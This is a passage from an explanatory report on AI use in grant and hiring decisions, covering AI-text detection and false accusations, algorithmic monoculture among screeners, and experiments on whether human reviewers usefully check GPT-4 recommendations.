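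At the NIH, the same increase in AI use was associated with a chance of funding about four percentage points higher, for example 24% instead of 20%. NIH awards with more AI text also led to about 5% more publications, though not to clearly more highly cited ones. At the NSF, AI use had no clear link with funding or publications, but the study included only 1,600 NSF proposals and could have missed a modest effect.

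Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) reports these results under a causal headline that the study cannot support. Comparing proposals by the same researcher controls for lasting traits such as talent, but not for differences between the proposals. Suppose a researcher writes her riskiest proposal by hand, because she cares about it, and lets an LLM draft a routine follow-up to an earlier grant. The follow-up will contain more AI text, resemble past awards more and perhaps have a better chance at the NIH, even if the LLM changed nothing of substance. Only an experiment that randomly assigned AI help to proposals could separate the LLM's effect from such differences. Qian and colleagues call their results correlations and treat their explanations for the difference between the agencies as speculation.

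If LLMs do make proposals more similar to those that won earlier awards, AI screening could strengthen this effect. Models trained on a funder's past decisions already tend to favour such proposals, and applicants would be submitting more of them.

### Detecting and penalising AI text

The NIH does not accept applications "substantially developed by AI" as the applicant's original work, although it permits limited AI assistance. The NSF encourages but does not require applicants to disclose their use of AI, Times Higher Education reports. A rule like the NIH's works only if someone can detect violations.

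Qian and colleagues' method estimates averages well because errors on single abstracts partly cancel out over thousands of them. One abstract contains few words, so an estimate that is good enough for research may be far too uncertain to justify accusing anyone. A figure of 12% also doesn't show whether the LLM corrected the grammar or supplied the idea, and the NIH's rule depends on that distinction.

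The number of false accusations also depends on how many applicants break the rule. Take an (invented) detector that catches 90% of the proposals that break it and wrongly flags 5% of the others, and a funder with 1,000 proposals:

| Proposals that break the rule | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of accusations that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 360 | 30 | 8% |
| 50 | 45 | 48 | 52% |

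The funder doesn't know which row it is in, so it can't tell from a vendor's claim that its detector is "95% accurate" how far to trust a flag. A researcher who wrote every word herself has little evidence against a flag unless she kept her drafts.

This risk is higher for people who write in a second language. Word-based detectors look for vocabulary that LLMs overuse, which in the American abstracts was mostly evaluative and elaborating words. People who learned English from formal texts may use the same stock phrases. A funder could check for this by running the detector on proposals that such applicants wrote before ChatGPT existed, since any flag would be false. The European Commission's findings on Horizon Europe suggest that this group has the best reason to use AI, so even a perfect detector would be hard on them. Penalizing AI wording gives native speakers back an advantage unrelated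 to their science.

Penalties for using AI also fall mainly on careless and honest people. A determined cheat can rephrase the text until it passes the detector, and an applicant who expects a penalty has a reason not to disclose AI use. An organisation that no longer learns much from cover letters can instead give them less weight, without accusing anybody.

### How a better screener can make hiring worse

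Algorithmic monoculture means that many organisations rely on the same or similar systems, so that their errors fall on the same people. It can hurt employers as well as applicants. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show this with a simple model:

1. Two firms each want to hire one person from the same group of candidates, whose true value neither firm knows.
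2. Each firm ranks the candidates with its own recruiter or uses a vendor's algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate than a recruiter, but it gives both firms the same ranking.
3. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest candidate on its ranking who is still available.

Suppose there are three candidates, worth 10, 5 and 0. A recruiter puts the best one first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires. (The figures assume the Mallows model, a standard model of noisy rankings in which every pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely, by 50% for recruiters and 54% for the algorithm.)

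| | The other firm uses a recruiter | The other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm uses a recruiter** | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| **Firm uses the algorithm** | 6.38 | 6.18 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. So both adopt it and get 6.18, although both would have got 6.21 if they had kept their recruiters. The loss comes from both firms making the same mistake: they both miss the best candidate if the algorithm puts her last, whereas if one firm's recruiter overlooks her, the other's may still notice her.

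Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two fairly natural conditions, there is always some algorithm better than the recruiters that has this effect, but they do not claim that most better algorithms do. In this example, the loss is about half a percent and occurs only if the algorithm ranks the best candidate first between 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. With a more accurate algorithm, both firms gain by sharing it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the possible loss in a related model of hiring and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in such markets. The case against sharing a screener depends more on how it affects the people it rejects.

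### Rejection by every employer

Suppose the pharmacy analyst applies to ten hospitals. She is qualified for all ten jobs, but each hospital wrongly rejects her with a probability of 0.3. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is

$$0.3^{10} \approx 0.000006$$

or about six in a million. If all ten use one screener that gives the same answer every time, it is three in ten. Each hospital that audits its own tool will find a false rejection rate of 30% in both cases, so none of them will notice the difference.

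This can happen even when the systems differ. Suppose a fifth of qualified applicants have something on their CV that most screeners dislike, such as a career gap, and each hospital rejects these applicants 90% of the time and the rest 15% of the time. The average rejection rate is still 30%, but about 7% of qualified applicants are rejected by all ten hospitals, more than 10,000 times as many as if the hospitals' errors were independent.

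The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman have argued that scale can turn an arbitrary decision into a serious wrong. An employer that rejects people for a silly reason, such as an odd layout, treats them badly but denies them only one chance. When every employer applies the same rule, those people lose access to a whole line of work without any reason that would justify it. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) recounts one of Creel's examples, Kyle Behm, whom one firm after another rejected. He eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently detected his mental health condition.

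The fact that employers still fill their vacancies doesn't answer the argument that monoculture makes the same people lose every time. If ten hospitals wrongly reject the analyst, ten other people get those jobs, so monoculture changes who is out of work but not how many people are. However, one person who misses ten jobs may give up looking, while ten people who each miss one can all try again with a fair chance.

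To measure how often this happens, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, divide the share of applicants whom every employer rejects by the share one would expect if the employers decided independently:

$$H = \frac{\text{share rejected by all employers}}{r_1 \times r_2 \times \dots \times r_k}$$

where $r_1$ is the first employer's rejection rate, and so on. If three employers each reject half of their applicants, one would expect all three to reject 12.5%. If they in fact reject 25%, then $H$ is 2. Dividing in this way stops strict employers from looking like a monoculture just because they reject a lot of people. In tests on standard datasets, models trained on the same data reliably failed the same individuals more often than chance would predict. Building different tools on one underlying model had mixed effects, which depended on how developers adapted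 it.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to real applicants. The vendor pymetrics gave the researchers records of 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played short online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, and a model for each position recommended or rejected them. Of those who applied to four positions, the software rejected 10% from all four. Of those who applied to ten, it rejected 4% from all ten. If every position had independently rejected the average 42%, the figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. The study's own analysis, which allowed for each position's rejection rate, also found that far more applicants were rejected from every position they applied to than chance would produce.

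Only 42 models served more than one company, so few applicants met the same model at different employers. The larger cause of the correlated decisions is probably that pymetrics kept each person's game results for 330 days and used them for every application in that time, so one poor performance affected all of them. When the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models, at least 52 recommended each applicant. Applicants would have needed about 25 applications to be almost certain of one recommendation, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

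Vendor-wide figures also hid larger differences between groups in individual positions. The software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.9, which meets the four-fifths guideline. But about 11% of positions failed the guideline for Black applicants, and those positions received 26% of the applications from Black applicants.

These data do not show how many of the rejections were mistakes. The researchers did not measure whether the games predict job performance, and a person who would do badly in ten similar jobs should be rejected from all ten.

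### Whether using different LLMs would help

Buying from different vendors would reduce the problems of shared software less than employers might hope, because different LLMs often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 LLMs to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people would probably also agree more often than chance predicts. But the more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided, even when different companies had made them, so replacing one leading model with another may change an employer's results very little.

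The researchers then had 20 LLMs rate how well 60 real CVs fitted 30 job descriptions, and treated the difference from a person's rating as the error. The errors of models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. Some of that correlation may come from the person's own mistakes, because if she rated a CV too harshly, every model would seem too generous. In the tests by Pagan and colleagues, nine LLMs from four companies ranked the same candidates almost identically, with an average correlation of at least 0.91. However, the candidates came from two groups chosen to differ in quality, which makes agreement easier.

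Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job:

| How employers choose | Applicants with no interview |
|---|---|
| All use one LLM | 75% |
| Each uses an LLM picked at random | About 20% |
| Each chooses at random | 0.3% |

(The first and last figures follow from arithmetic.) Variety therefore greatly reduces exclusion, but leaves it far higher than it would be if the decisions were independent. Some of those 20% were no doubt poor fits for the job.

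Kim and colleagues also simulated labour markets with up to 60 applicants and 30 employers, each hiring one person. Some of the results favour shared screening. When all employers used one LLM, the applicants who got offers tended to get several and could take the job they liked best. Sending many applications also helped less. Applicants who sent 30 were about twice as likely to find a job as those who sent one, compared with seven times as likely when employers chose at random. Employers hired the best people when they used the newest LLMs, whose greater accuracy outweighed their more similar errors. Among the arrangements that used LLMs, employers did worst when they relied on a single one picked at random.

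The agreement between LLMs seems to come largely from post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give useful answers. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested ten open models before and after this stage. Each model repeatedly chose between two candidates for a job. Bone and colleagues counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually chose the other one. Post-training raised the share of excluded candidates from 5.6% to 17.3%.

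Ten flawless judges would exclude about half of all candidates by this measure, because they would always agree on the better candidate, so a high exclusion rate alone does not show that the models judge badly. Post-trained models did respond more to job titles, skills and degrees. The differences between groups are more worrying, because the researchers changed only the name and graduation date on a profile, not the qualifications. The post-trained models excluded 20.1% of older candidates and 14.5% of younger ones. Post-training made eight of the ten models less favourable to older people. Differences by race and gender were smaller and less consistent. Having the same record at an older age is no reason to expect someone to do the job worse, although an employer might say that person has achieved less for their age.

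Even copies of one LLM don't make exactly the same errors when they run separately. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between their errors in a forecasting test, and estimates that ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. So ten hospitals that use the same LLM with different prompts would probably exclude fewer than three in ten qualified applicants, but still far more than six in a million. An employer that averages the scores from ten runs of its LLM also gets much less information than ten independent opinions would provide.

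### Whether recruiters also reject the same people

Defenders of AI screening can fairly reply that recruiters share prejudices too. Many have read the same advice about career gaps, and many prefer the same universities. If nine in ten recruiters dislike a gap, the calculation for the ten hospitals gives the same result without any software. Bommasani and colleagues accept in their 2022 paper that hiring managers often agreed before algorithms existed, partly because they wanted the same things and partly because they shared the same biases. But they argue that employers' needs differ and that bias is uneven, as Kline and colleagues found.

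Bommasani and colleagues (2026) tested this with the results of Kline and colleagues' fictitious applications. The share of applicants whom every company ignored was almost exactly what independent decisions would produce, whereas the share in the pymetrics data was much higher. The researchers suggest that the excess may be distinctive to screening by a single vendor.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues designed their fictitious applicants to be equally appealing, so none was weak enough for every company to reject on merit. Real applicants differ in ability, and even recruiters with no opinions or prejudices in common would tend to reject the weakest. The data suggest that prejudice about traits such as name and age was not uniform enough to exclude the same people everywhere, but they cannot show whether recruiters' decisions about real CVs are less alike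 than those made by software.

The evidence is mixed on whether human reviewers agree with each other more than LLMs do. The Swedish fellowship panels agreed more than LLMs did, but pairs of British grant reviewers agreed far less than the LLMs that ranked job candidates. These figures don't settle the question, because they come from different applications and a panel's score varies less than one person's.

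A fair comparison would need the following:

1. Ten employers with similar vacancies receive the same few hundred real applications.
2. At each employer, recruiters sort them without software, and the employer's AI tool sorts them separately.
3. Both advance the same number of people, because a stricter screener excludes more applicants whether or not it shares anyone's errors.
4. Independent assessors with plenty of time decide who was qualified.
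5. The researchers count how many qualified people all ten recruiters rejected, and how many all ten tools rejected.

The pymetrics study includes real applicants and the software's decisions about them, but not recruiters' decisions about the same people or any judgement of who was qualified. Kim and colleagues have only one set of human ratings, for some of the CVs, so they can't show how often ten recruiters would make the same mistake. No employer can run the comparison alone, since it has only its own decisions. Bone and colleagues propose that regulators measure how closely different firms' biases match, which would require employers or their vendors to hand over the data.

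## Whether human review of AI recommendations works

Organisations that screen with AI usually assure applicants that the software only recommends and a person makes the final decision. The case for AI screening also depends on people staying in control of the result, which is its fourth premise. If a careful person checks every recommendation, an LLM that misreads CVs or marks down career gaps does limited harm.

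The assurance protects applicants only if three things are true:

1. The reviewer notices when a recommendation is wrong.
2. The reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce.
3. The reviewer has enough time.

Reviewers can fail by accepting a machine's recommendation without enough independent checking, a tendency called automation bias. Overrides, which are human decisions that depart from the AI's recommendation, also do damage when the recommendation was good.

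### How review can make results worse

Suppose the hospital's LLM sorts 500 applications and gets 50 of them wrong. A recruiter reviews the recommendations and corrects 30 of the 50 errors, but she also overturns 45 of the 450 correct recommendations. Although she caught most of the LLM's errors, the hospital ends up with 65 errors instead of 50.

More generally, let $e$ be the share of the AI's recommendations that are wrong, $c$ the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and $w$ the share of right recommendations that the reviewer overturns. Review reduces the number of errors only if

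$$c \times e > w \times (1 - e)$$

The recruiter corrected 60% of the errors, so review would have helped only if she had overturned fewer than 6.7% of the right recommendations. If the LLM had been wrong in just 2% of cases, the limit would have been 1.2%. The better the AI, the more accurate a reviewer has to be to improve on it. (The formula counts all errors equally. A hospital that cares mostly about false rejections could ask her to review only the rejections.)

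The override rate alone doesn't show whether human review works. Two recruiters might each review 100 recommendations, 10 of which are wrong, and each overturn 10. If one overturns eight wrong recommendations and two right ones, four errors result. If the other overturns one wrong recommendation and nine right ones, 18 errors result. An employer can't tell which recruiter did better unless it knows which recommendations were wrong, and for rejected applicants it usually doesn't.

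### GPT-4 and the teaching fellowships in Ghana

*Finding Talent in the Age of AI* (Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2025) tested human review on real applicants and followed them until the employer hired or rejected them. The employer was a Ghanaian non-profit that recruits recent graduates to teach in poor rural schools for two years. Applicants answer six essay questions, and evaluators grade each answer from 1 to 5 against a rubric. The non-profit invites everyone with a total of at least 18 to an assessment day.

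The researchers randomly assigned 697 applications from 2023 to three procedures. In the first, evaluators graded alone. In the second, they entered a grade, saw GPT-4's grade for the same answer, and then entered a final grade. For half of these applications, they also saw GPT-4's reasons. In the third, only GPT-4's grades counted. Other evaluators ran the assessment day and scored everyone again, without knowing which procedure had let each person through.

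| | People only | People with GPT-4's advice | GPT-4 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 194 | 328 | 175 |
| Reached the cut-off | 59% | 66% | 93% |
| Attended the assessment day | 28% | 33% | 48% |
| Received an offer | 21% | 25% | 39% |
| Accepted and joined | 15% | 16% | 26% |

After adjusting for differences between the applications, Awuah and colleagues found that full automation raised the share of applicants hired by 10.9 percentage points, or 73%. GPT-4's advice to evaluators raised it by only 1.9 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The margin of error is wide enough that the true increase from the advice could also be several points.

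The evaluators made little use of GPT-4's advice. Their first grade differed from GPT-4's on 64% of answers, and in 81% of those cases their final grade still differed. They accepted grades lower than their own much more readily than higher ones, departing from GPT-4's grade 45% of the time when it was lower and 87% of the time when it was higher.

Evaluators also took longer with advice, spending an average of 193 seconds on an answer compared with 170 without it, or about 19 minutes per application instead of 17. They read slightly faster at first when they knew that advice was coming, but when GPT-4's advice differed from their own judgment, they lost more time than they had saved.

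Some of the overrides were a reaction to essays that applicants had written with AI. ChatGPT had come out a few months earlier, and a detection tool classified 45% of the answers as AI-written, compared with none from the year before at the same settings. The rubric had no rule about AI, but the evaluators became more suspicious of AI-written essays as they read more applications. They overrode GPT-4 on about 58% of AI-written answers and 50% of the others. Seeing GPT-4's reasons made them follow it more often, but only on essays that did not look AI-written.

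The suspicion seems to have been wrong about these applicants. When GPT-4 alone decided, about 43% of people with fully AI-written applications got an offer, compared with 37% of everyone else. When evaluators decided with GPT-4's advice, the figures were about 16% and 29%. The evaluators had in effect added their own criterion, which did not help them find good teachers. Later applicants may differ, since using ChatGPT in early 2023 perhaps indicated something about a person that it no longer does.

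### Whether GPT-4 chose better people or turned fewer away

The gain in hiring does not show that GPT-4 chose better people, because GPT-4 also gave higher grades, averaging 3.7 compared with the evaluators' 3.0. The cut-off of 18 is an average of 3 per answer, so it excluded 41% of applicants when people graded but only 7% when GPT-4 did.

Screening with GPT-4 removed only 7% of applicants. If the non-profit had invited every applicant to the assessment day without reading the essays, it would have hired at least as large a share of them. Most of the 11-point gain therefore came from screening out fewer people, and the organisation could probably have achieved much of it by lowering the cut-off its human evaluators used.

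Under the GPT-4 procedure, the organisation sent out 33 more invitations for every 100 applicants and hired 11 more people. That suits a non-profit that leaves places empty when it can't find enough good candidates, but an employer with one vacancy would have held many more interviews and still hired one person. Awuah and colleagues acknowledge that the results might differ where interviews cost more.

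The organisation hired 25 of every 100 people it invited when evaluators graded alone, 25 when they had advice and 28 when GPT-4 decided. The evaluators invited 59% of applicants and GPT-4 invited 93%, so if the evaluators had been good at picking, the people they invited should have included a higher share of future teachers. Judging from the GPT-4 group, inviting a random 59% of applicants would have led to about 16 hires per 100 applicants, while the evaluators' choices led to 15. The difference is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that their screening was better than random selection.

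A separate comparison gives better evidence for GPT-4's judgement, because it looks only at the applicants whom each procedure ranked highest. This table shows how many of them received an offer:

| Applicants with the highest grades | People only | GPT-4 only |
|---|---|---|
| Top 50 | 32% | 49% |
| Top 30 | 31% | 57% |
| Top 10 | 33% | 71% |

Applicants whom GPT-4 ranked higher were much more likely to get an offer, but among the evaluators' favourites, a higher rank made an offer no more likely. The sample is small, with only 63 people in the top-ten groups for all three procedures, even with ties. Still, the results suggest that GPT-4 judged these essays better than the evaluators did, and that overrides therefore mostly replaced GPT-4's grades with less informative ones. The premise that reviewers correct more errors than they introduce probably did not hold in Ghana.

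### Advice to reject at MIT Solve

People followed AI advice much more readily in an experiment by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, in *The Narrative AI Advantage*. MIT Solve, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology programme that funds ventures with a social purpose, receives thousands of applications a year and rejects about half at the first screening. The researchers took 48 of the 531 proposals for its 2024 health challenge and asked 228 people to pass or fail them. Seventy-two were staff, reviewers or others connected with MIT Solve, and 156 were students and recent graduates.

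Each person screened proposals in two of three conditions: with no AI, with GPT-4's recommendations, or with its recommendations and written reasons. A timer limited them to two and a half minutes per proposal. GPT-4 had recommended passing 20 of the 48 proposals. The researchers had chosen its threshold to match the organisers' aim of removing more than half, though they describe the exact value as somewhat arbitrary.

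Screeners passed 68% of proposals without AI, 62% with recommendations and 57% with recommendations and reasons. Taking both kinds of advice together, AI made them 9 percentage points more likely to reject. How often they agreed with GPT-4 depended on the grounds for its recommendation:

| GPT-4's recommendation | Agreed without seeing it | Agreed when they saw it | Agreed when they also saw reasons |
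|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail on a factual criterion | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Fail on a matter of judgement | 24% | 44% | 56% |

MIT Solve's factual criteria include whether the venture has at least a prototype. The criteria that require judgement are whether the application is complete and intelligible, and whether it is good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time. Three-quarters of screeners working without AI advice disagreed with GPT-4's rejections on these judgement criteria. A recommendation without reasons persuaded 20% of all screeners to agree with GPT-4, and adding written reasons persuaded another 12%. Experts and non-experts responded similarly to advice to reject, so knowing the field did little to protect screeners from being swayed.

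Agreeing with AI advice more often improves decisions only if the advice is good. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a conference version of the study covering 3,002 decisions, reports that screeners chose better with AI recommendations than without them, and that adding reasons brought no further improvement. The results for reasons are less favourable in both the earlier version and the newest one. According to *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), the newest version finds that recommendations improved decisions only when given without reasons. The reasons led screeners to reject considerably more proposals that an independent panel of experts would have advanced, and discouraged them from overriding GPT-4 when it was wrong.

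In all versions, adding reasons to the recommendations increased compliance but did not improve decisions. The versions differ on whether recommendations with reasons led to better decisions than no advice. All of them use other experts' opinions, rather than the ventures' outcomes, to measure decision quality.

At MIT Solve, two people normally screen each proposal independently and discuss it only if they disagree. If both see the same AI advice, they will agree more often, including when they are both wrong. An organisation that adds AI to a process like this therefore loses some of the protection the second reader provided.

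### Why written reasons can increase deference

Reasons should help a reviewer find mistakes. If an LLM writes that the pharmacy analyst lacks SQL, a recruiter who knows that PostgreSQL uses SQL can see the error at once. Reviewers can check reasons that make factual claims, which may be why reasons did not increase agreement on MIT Solve's factual criteria.

A screener can't check a reason such as "the plan for reaching patients is not convincing" by looking up a fact. They have to read the proposal and form their own opinion, but being given the reason makes that seem less necessary. A screener who sees only "fail: quality" has to search the proposal to understand the verdict, and may find that they disagree with it. Adding a fluent paragraph gives them an explanation without that search.

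The time limit adds to this. The reasons ran to about 200 words for each criterion. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, the reasons for one criterion take 50 seconds to read, a third of the time available for the whole proposal.

The reason GPT-4 gives for a recommendation is also weaker evidence than it looks. GPT-4 generates both in the same process, so the reason does not independently confirm the recommendation, and it is not a record of how the model reached that recommendation. Lane and colleagues found that screeners complied more when the reasons were persuasive and consistent across criteria, but an LLM can easily write such reasons for a proposal it has misjudged.

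A different kind of explanation can prompt people to override an AI. In a lending experiment reported in *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) gave people an AI's predictions of which borrowers would default. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised women or non-white borrowers, people were more likely to override it. They could not have seen this penalty without the explanations. But when people's bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. A recruiter with a target for filling vacancies might also prefer not to see explanations that could reveal discrimination.

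### Biased advice and very good advice

Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether people filter out racial bias in AI recommendations. They asked 528 people to screen CVs of comparable quality for 16 occupations, with or without simulated AI recommendations. People who saw no recommendations, or racially neutral ones, selected candidates of each race at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, people favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. Some followed the bias even though they thought the recommendations were poor. Surati and colleagues point out that the participants were not human resources professionals, so experienced recruiters might do better.

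When two candidates are equally good, choosing either one is defensible, so reviewers who look at one file at a time miss a bias that appears only across hundreds of choices. Reviewers do sometimes reduce a bias anyway. At the Danish job portal Jobindex, the group recruiters picked from the algorithm's list was more gender-balanced than the algorithm's top candidates, although men still had the advantage.

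Better software can also weaken review, because people become less attentive. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 CVs and randomly varied the quality of the AI advice they received. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on the CVs, were more likely to select the candidates it recommended, and judged the applications less accurately than those with the worse AI. More experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect.

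Saving effort is a reasonable response when errors are rare, though laziness is another possible explanation. Suppose checking a recommendation takes five minutes. If the AI is wrong one time in five, a recruiter finds an error every 25 minutes. If it is wrong one time in 50, she finds one about every four hours, and most people would start to skim long before then. Combined with the formula for review, this makes a good system doubly hard to oversee, because the reviewer has fewer errors to find and catches a smaller share of them.

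### Why people override too much and too little

The evaluators in Ghana ignored advice that would have helped them, while many of MIT Solve's screeners accepted reasons that did not help. In Ghana, about 19% of those who initially disagreed with GPT-4 adopted its grade. At MIT Solve, advice removed roughly 41–46% of the initial disagreement. The contrast is large, although the two experiments measured agreement differently. In Ghana, an evaluator who moved from 2 to 3 when GPT-4 had given a 4 still counted as overriding it.

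What reviewers did before they saw the advice probably explains some of the contrast. In Ghana, they had to enter their own grade first, and people are reluctant to abandon an opinion they have just recorded. At MIT Solve, they could look at GPT-4's recommendation before forming an opinion. In interviews afterwards, several screeners suggested letting people form their own opinion first.

The time per application also differed. The evaluators spent about 17 minutes even without advice, while the screeners had two and a half. A person with a few seconds left and no firm view has good reason to follow the recommendation.

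In both experiments, people shifted further toward GPT-4's assessment when it was harsher than their own. This held in Ghana, where GPT-4 was usually more generous than the evaluators, and at MIT Solve, where it was usually stricter than the screeners. Perhaps a low mark prompts people to look for a fault, and most applications have one. Perhaps they also feel safer rejecting someone than advancing a person who turns out to be weak, because only the second mistake comes to light. Neither experiment tested these explanations. If the pattern holds more widely, human review will do more to correct an AI's mistaken advances than its mistaken rejections.

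Finally, reviewers react to what they think they know about the AI. The evaluators in Ghana trusted GPT-4 less once they noticed that it did not penalise AI-written essays. Several recruiters whom Surati and colleagues interviewed were similarly suspicious of CVs that matched the job too perfectly, and some fell back on "gut instinct" and "vibe checks" because they no longer trusted written applications.

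The same interviews show that a recruiter can make both kinds of mistake on the same day, overriding AI too readily when she rejects a polished CV on instinct, then trusting it too much when she passes on an AI-written interview summary without checking it against the transcript. One director described a team that felt in charge of its decision while ranking candidates with a rubric AI had written. The team noticed only later that the rubric's seventh item, which they had not chosen, was something no interviewer had asked about.

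An organisation has to find out whether its own reviewers trust its software too much or too little under their usual time pressure, because neither can be assumed in advance.

### Seven seconds per rejection

Suppose a recruiter has an hour to check 500 applications that the AI proposes to reject. She has 7.2 seconds for each. At 240 words a minute, she can read about 29 words in that time, too few to finish even the two sentences from the pharmacy analyst's application. She could confirm that each file has a name and a reason attached, but not that the reason is right.

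Here is how long the same 500 would take at other speeds:

| Time per application | Where the figure comes from | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 7 seconds | One hour for the whole list | 1 hour |
| 2.5 minutes | The timer in the MIT Solve experiment | 21 hours |
| 5 minutes | A recruiter's quick but proper read | 42 hours |
| 17 minutes | Evaluators in Ghana, without advice | 142 hours |

An employer with 42 hours for this would not need the AI to sort the applications. The main problem with the assurance that a person decides is that if the software saves time because people no longer read most applications, they can't also be checking its work on them.

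The recruiter can make better use of her hour by giving five minutes each to 12 rejections. If she picks them at random, she will learn only a little about the system. In the earlier example, the hospital's screening rejected 400 applicants, 10 of them good. If she read 12 of those files at random, the chance of missing all 10 good applicants would be nearly three in four. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, she would need to read about 100 files, which takes more than eight hours. A hospital that recruits all year could review that many over several months.

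Alternatively, she could read the 12 rejections closest to the cut-off, where mistakes are usually more common. This finds more wrongly rejected applicants per hour but misses anyone the AI has badly misjudged. The pharmacy analyst ranked 400th of 500, so nobody checking borderline cases would open her file. A sensible employer would do some of both kinds of check.

### Conditions for meaningful human involvement

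Meaningful human involvement is review by a person who has the time, information and authority to change the outcome. The experiments suggest what such review requires in practice.

Reviewers need enough time to read each application, which in most cases means reviewing fewer of them. Lane and colleagues suggest that LLMs could filter on factual criteria and leave matters of judgement to people working closely with the software. This would let people spend longer on each remaining case, though LLMs can also get factual criteria wrong, as when one misses PostgreSQL.

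Besides the AI's explanation of its decision, the reviewer needs the original application, the actual criteria and some idea of how the system tends to fail. It also helps if she has information the AI lacked, such as what the hiring manager said on the phone. A reviewer who has only the AI's summary can check whether it supports the recommendation, but will not find what the summary left out.

Reviewers' judgements stay independent if they record them before seeing the AI's recommendation. In Ghana, however, this took extra time, and the evaluators then stuck to their own grades when GPT-4's were better. An organisation could instead collect the human and AI judgements separately and combine them by a fixed rule, such as an average, or send every disagreement to a second person. Neither experiment tested these arrangements.

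A reviewer has authority only if overriding the AI is a realistic option. Recruiters who must justify every override in writing, but not every agreement, will agree more often. Some of the recruiters Surati and colleagues interviewed had company goals that required them to use AI to be more productive, and slow, careful checking does not look productive. Reviewers should also have someone to tell when the same mistake keeps appearing, because fixing the prompt once is more useful than correcting the mistake in 40 files.

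Human review also depends on reviewers staying good at the job. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that people stay competent to oversee AI by practising the work themselves, and that AI is now doing that work. The interviews with recruiters offer some support. One said of reading CVs herself, "I'm not going to read that." A recruiter early in her career worried that she might one day be unable to work without ChatGPT. An employer could ask each reviewer to screen some applications every month without AI, which would also give the employer human decisions to compare with the software's.

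None of these conditions guarantees that review works, so an organisation should measure it. The hospital could have two experienced assessors carefully review 100 old applications and agree on which to advance. It would then mix these into the recruiter's normal queue, some with wrong recommendations and some with right ones. Her decisions would give it estimates of $c$ and $w$, and it can get $e$ by running the LLM on the same files. It would have to repeat the test after changing the LLM, because a better one may make her less attentive. The hospital should tell staff that it runs such tests, or they will reasonably feel tricked.

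People can also oversee AI screening without reviewing applications one at a time. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), which draws on fieldwork with AI agents in a biology laboratory, distinguishes auditing after the work, monitoring during it, and steering, which means setting the task and its boundaries beforehand. It concludes that all three are necessary and that each has limits. In screening, steering would include writing the rubric and choosing the cut-off. Because these decisions affect every applicant, an hour of careful work on the rubric probably protects more people than an hour spent approving a list of 500 rejections.

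### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks that rules requiring a human reviewer can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used by governments. His argument has two steps:

1. The evidence suggests that people cannot do what the policies expect of them. They are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong, and often follow it when they should not or override it when they should not.
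2. Rules that rely on this oversight therefore give false reassurance. They make it acceptable to use a flawed algorithm, because a person is supposedly there to catch its mistakes, and they let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for its quality.

Green would require a public body to show, before using an algorithm, that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review its justification. A research council that wanted to use an LLM for triage would need evidence that its staff could catch the LLM's errors, and a policy statement about human control would not be enough.

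The experiments on screening mostly support his first step, but some results are more encouraging. MIT Solve's screeners made better decisions with bare recommendations than without them, and weak evidence from Ghana suggests that advice helped with applications that were not fully AI-written. The "la Caixa" Foundation rejects a flagged proposal early only if two people who have read it agree. Review seems to do some good when reviewers have real work to do and few enough cases to do it properly.

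Defenders of oversight can also point to people who caught a machine's error. In *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, Hallsworth recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 saw alarms reporting an American nuclear attack and correctly judged them false. Hallsworth attributes such successes to supervisors knowing that their instruments can be wrong. That is a reason to train reviewers in how the software fails, but a recruiter's situation is very different from Petrov's. He had every reason to think hard about one alarming message, while a recruiter has 500 routine recommendations to judge, and the wrong ones look like the rest.

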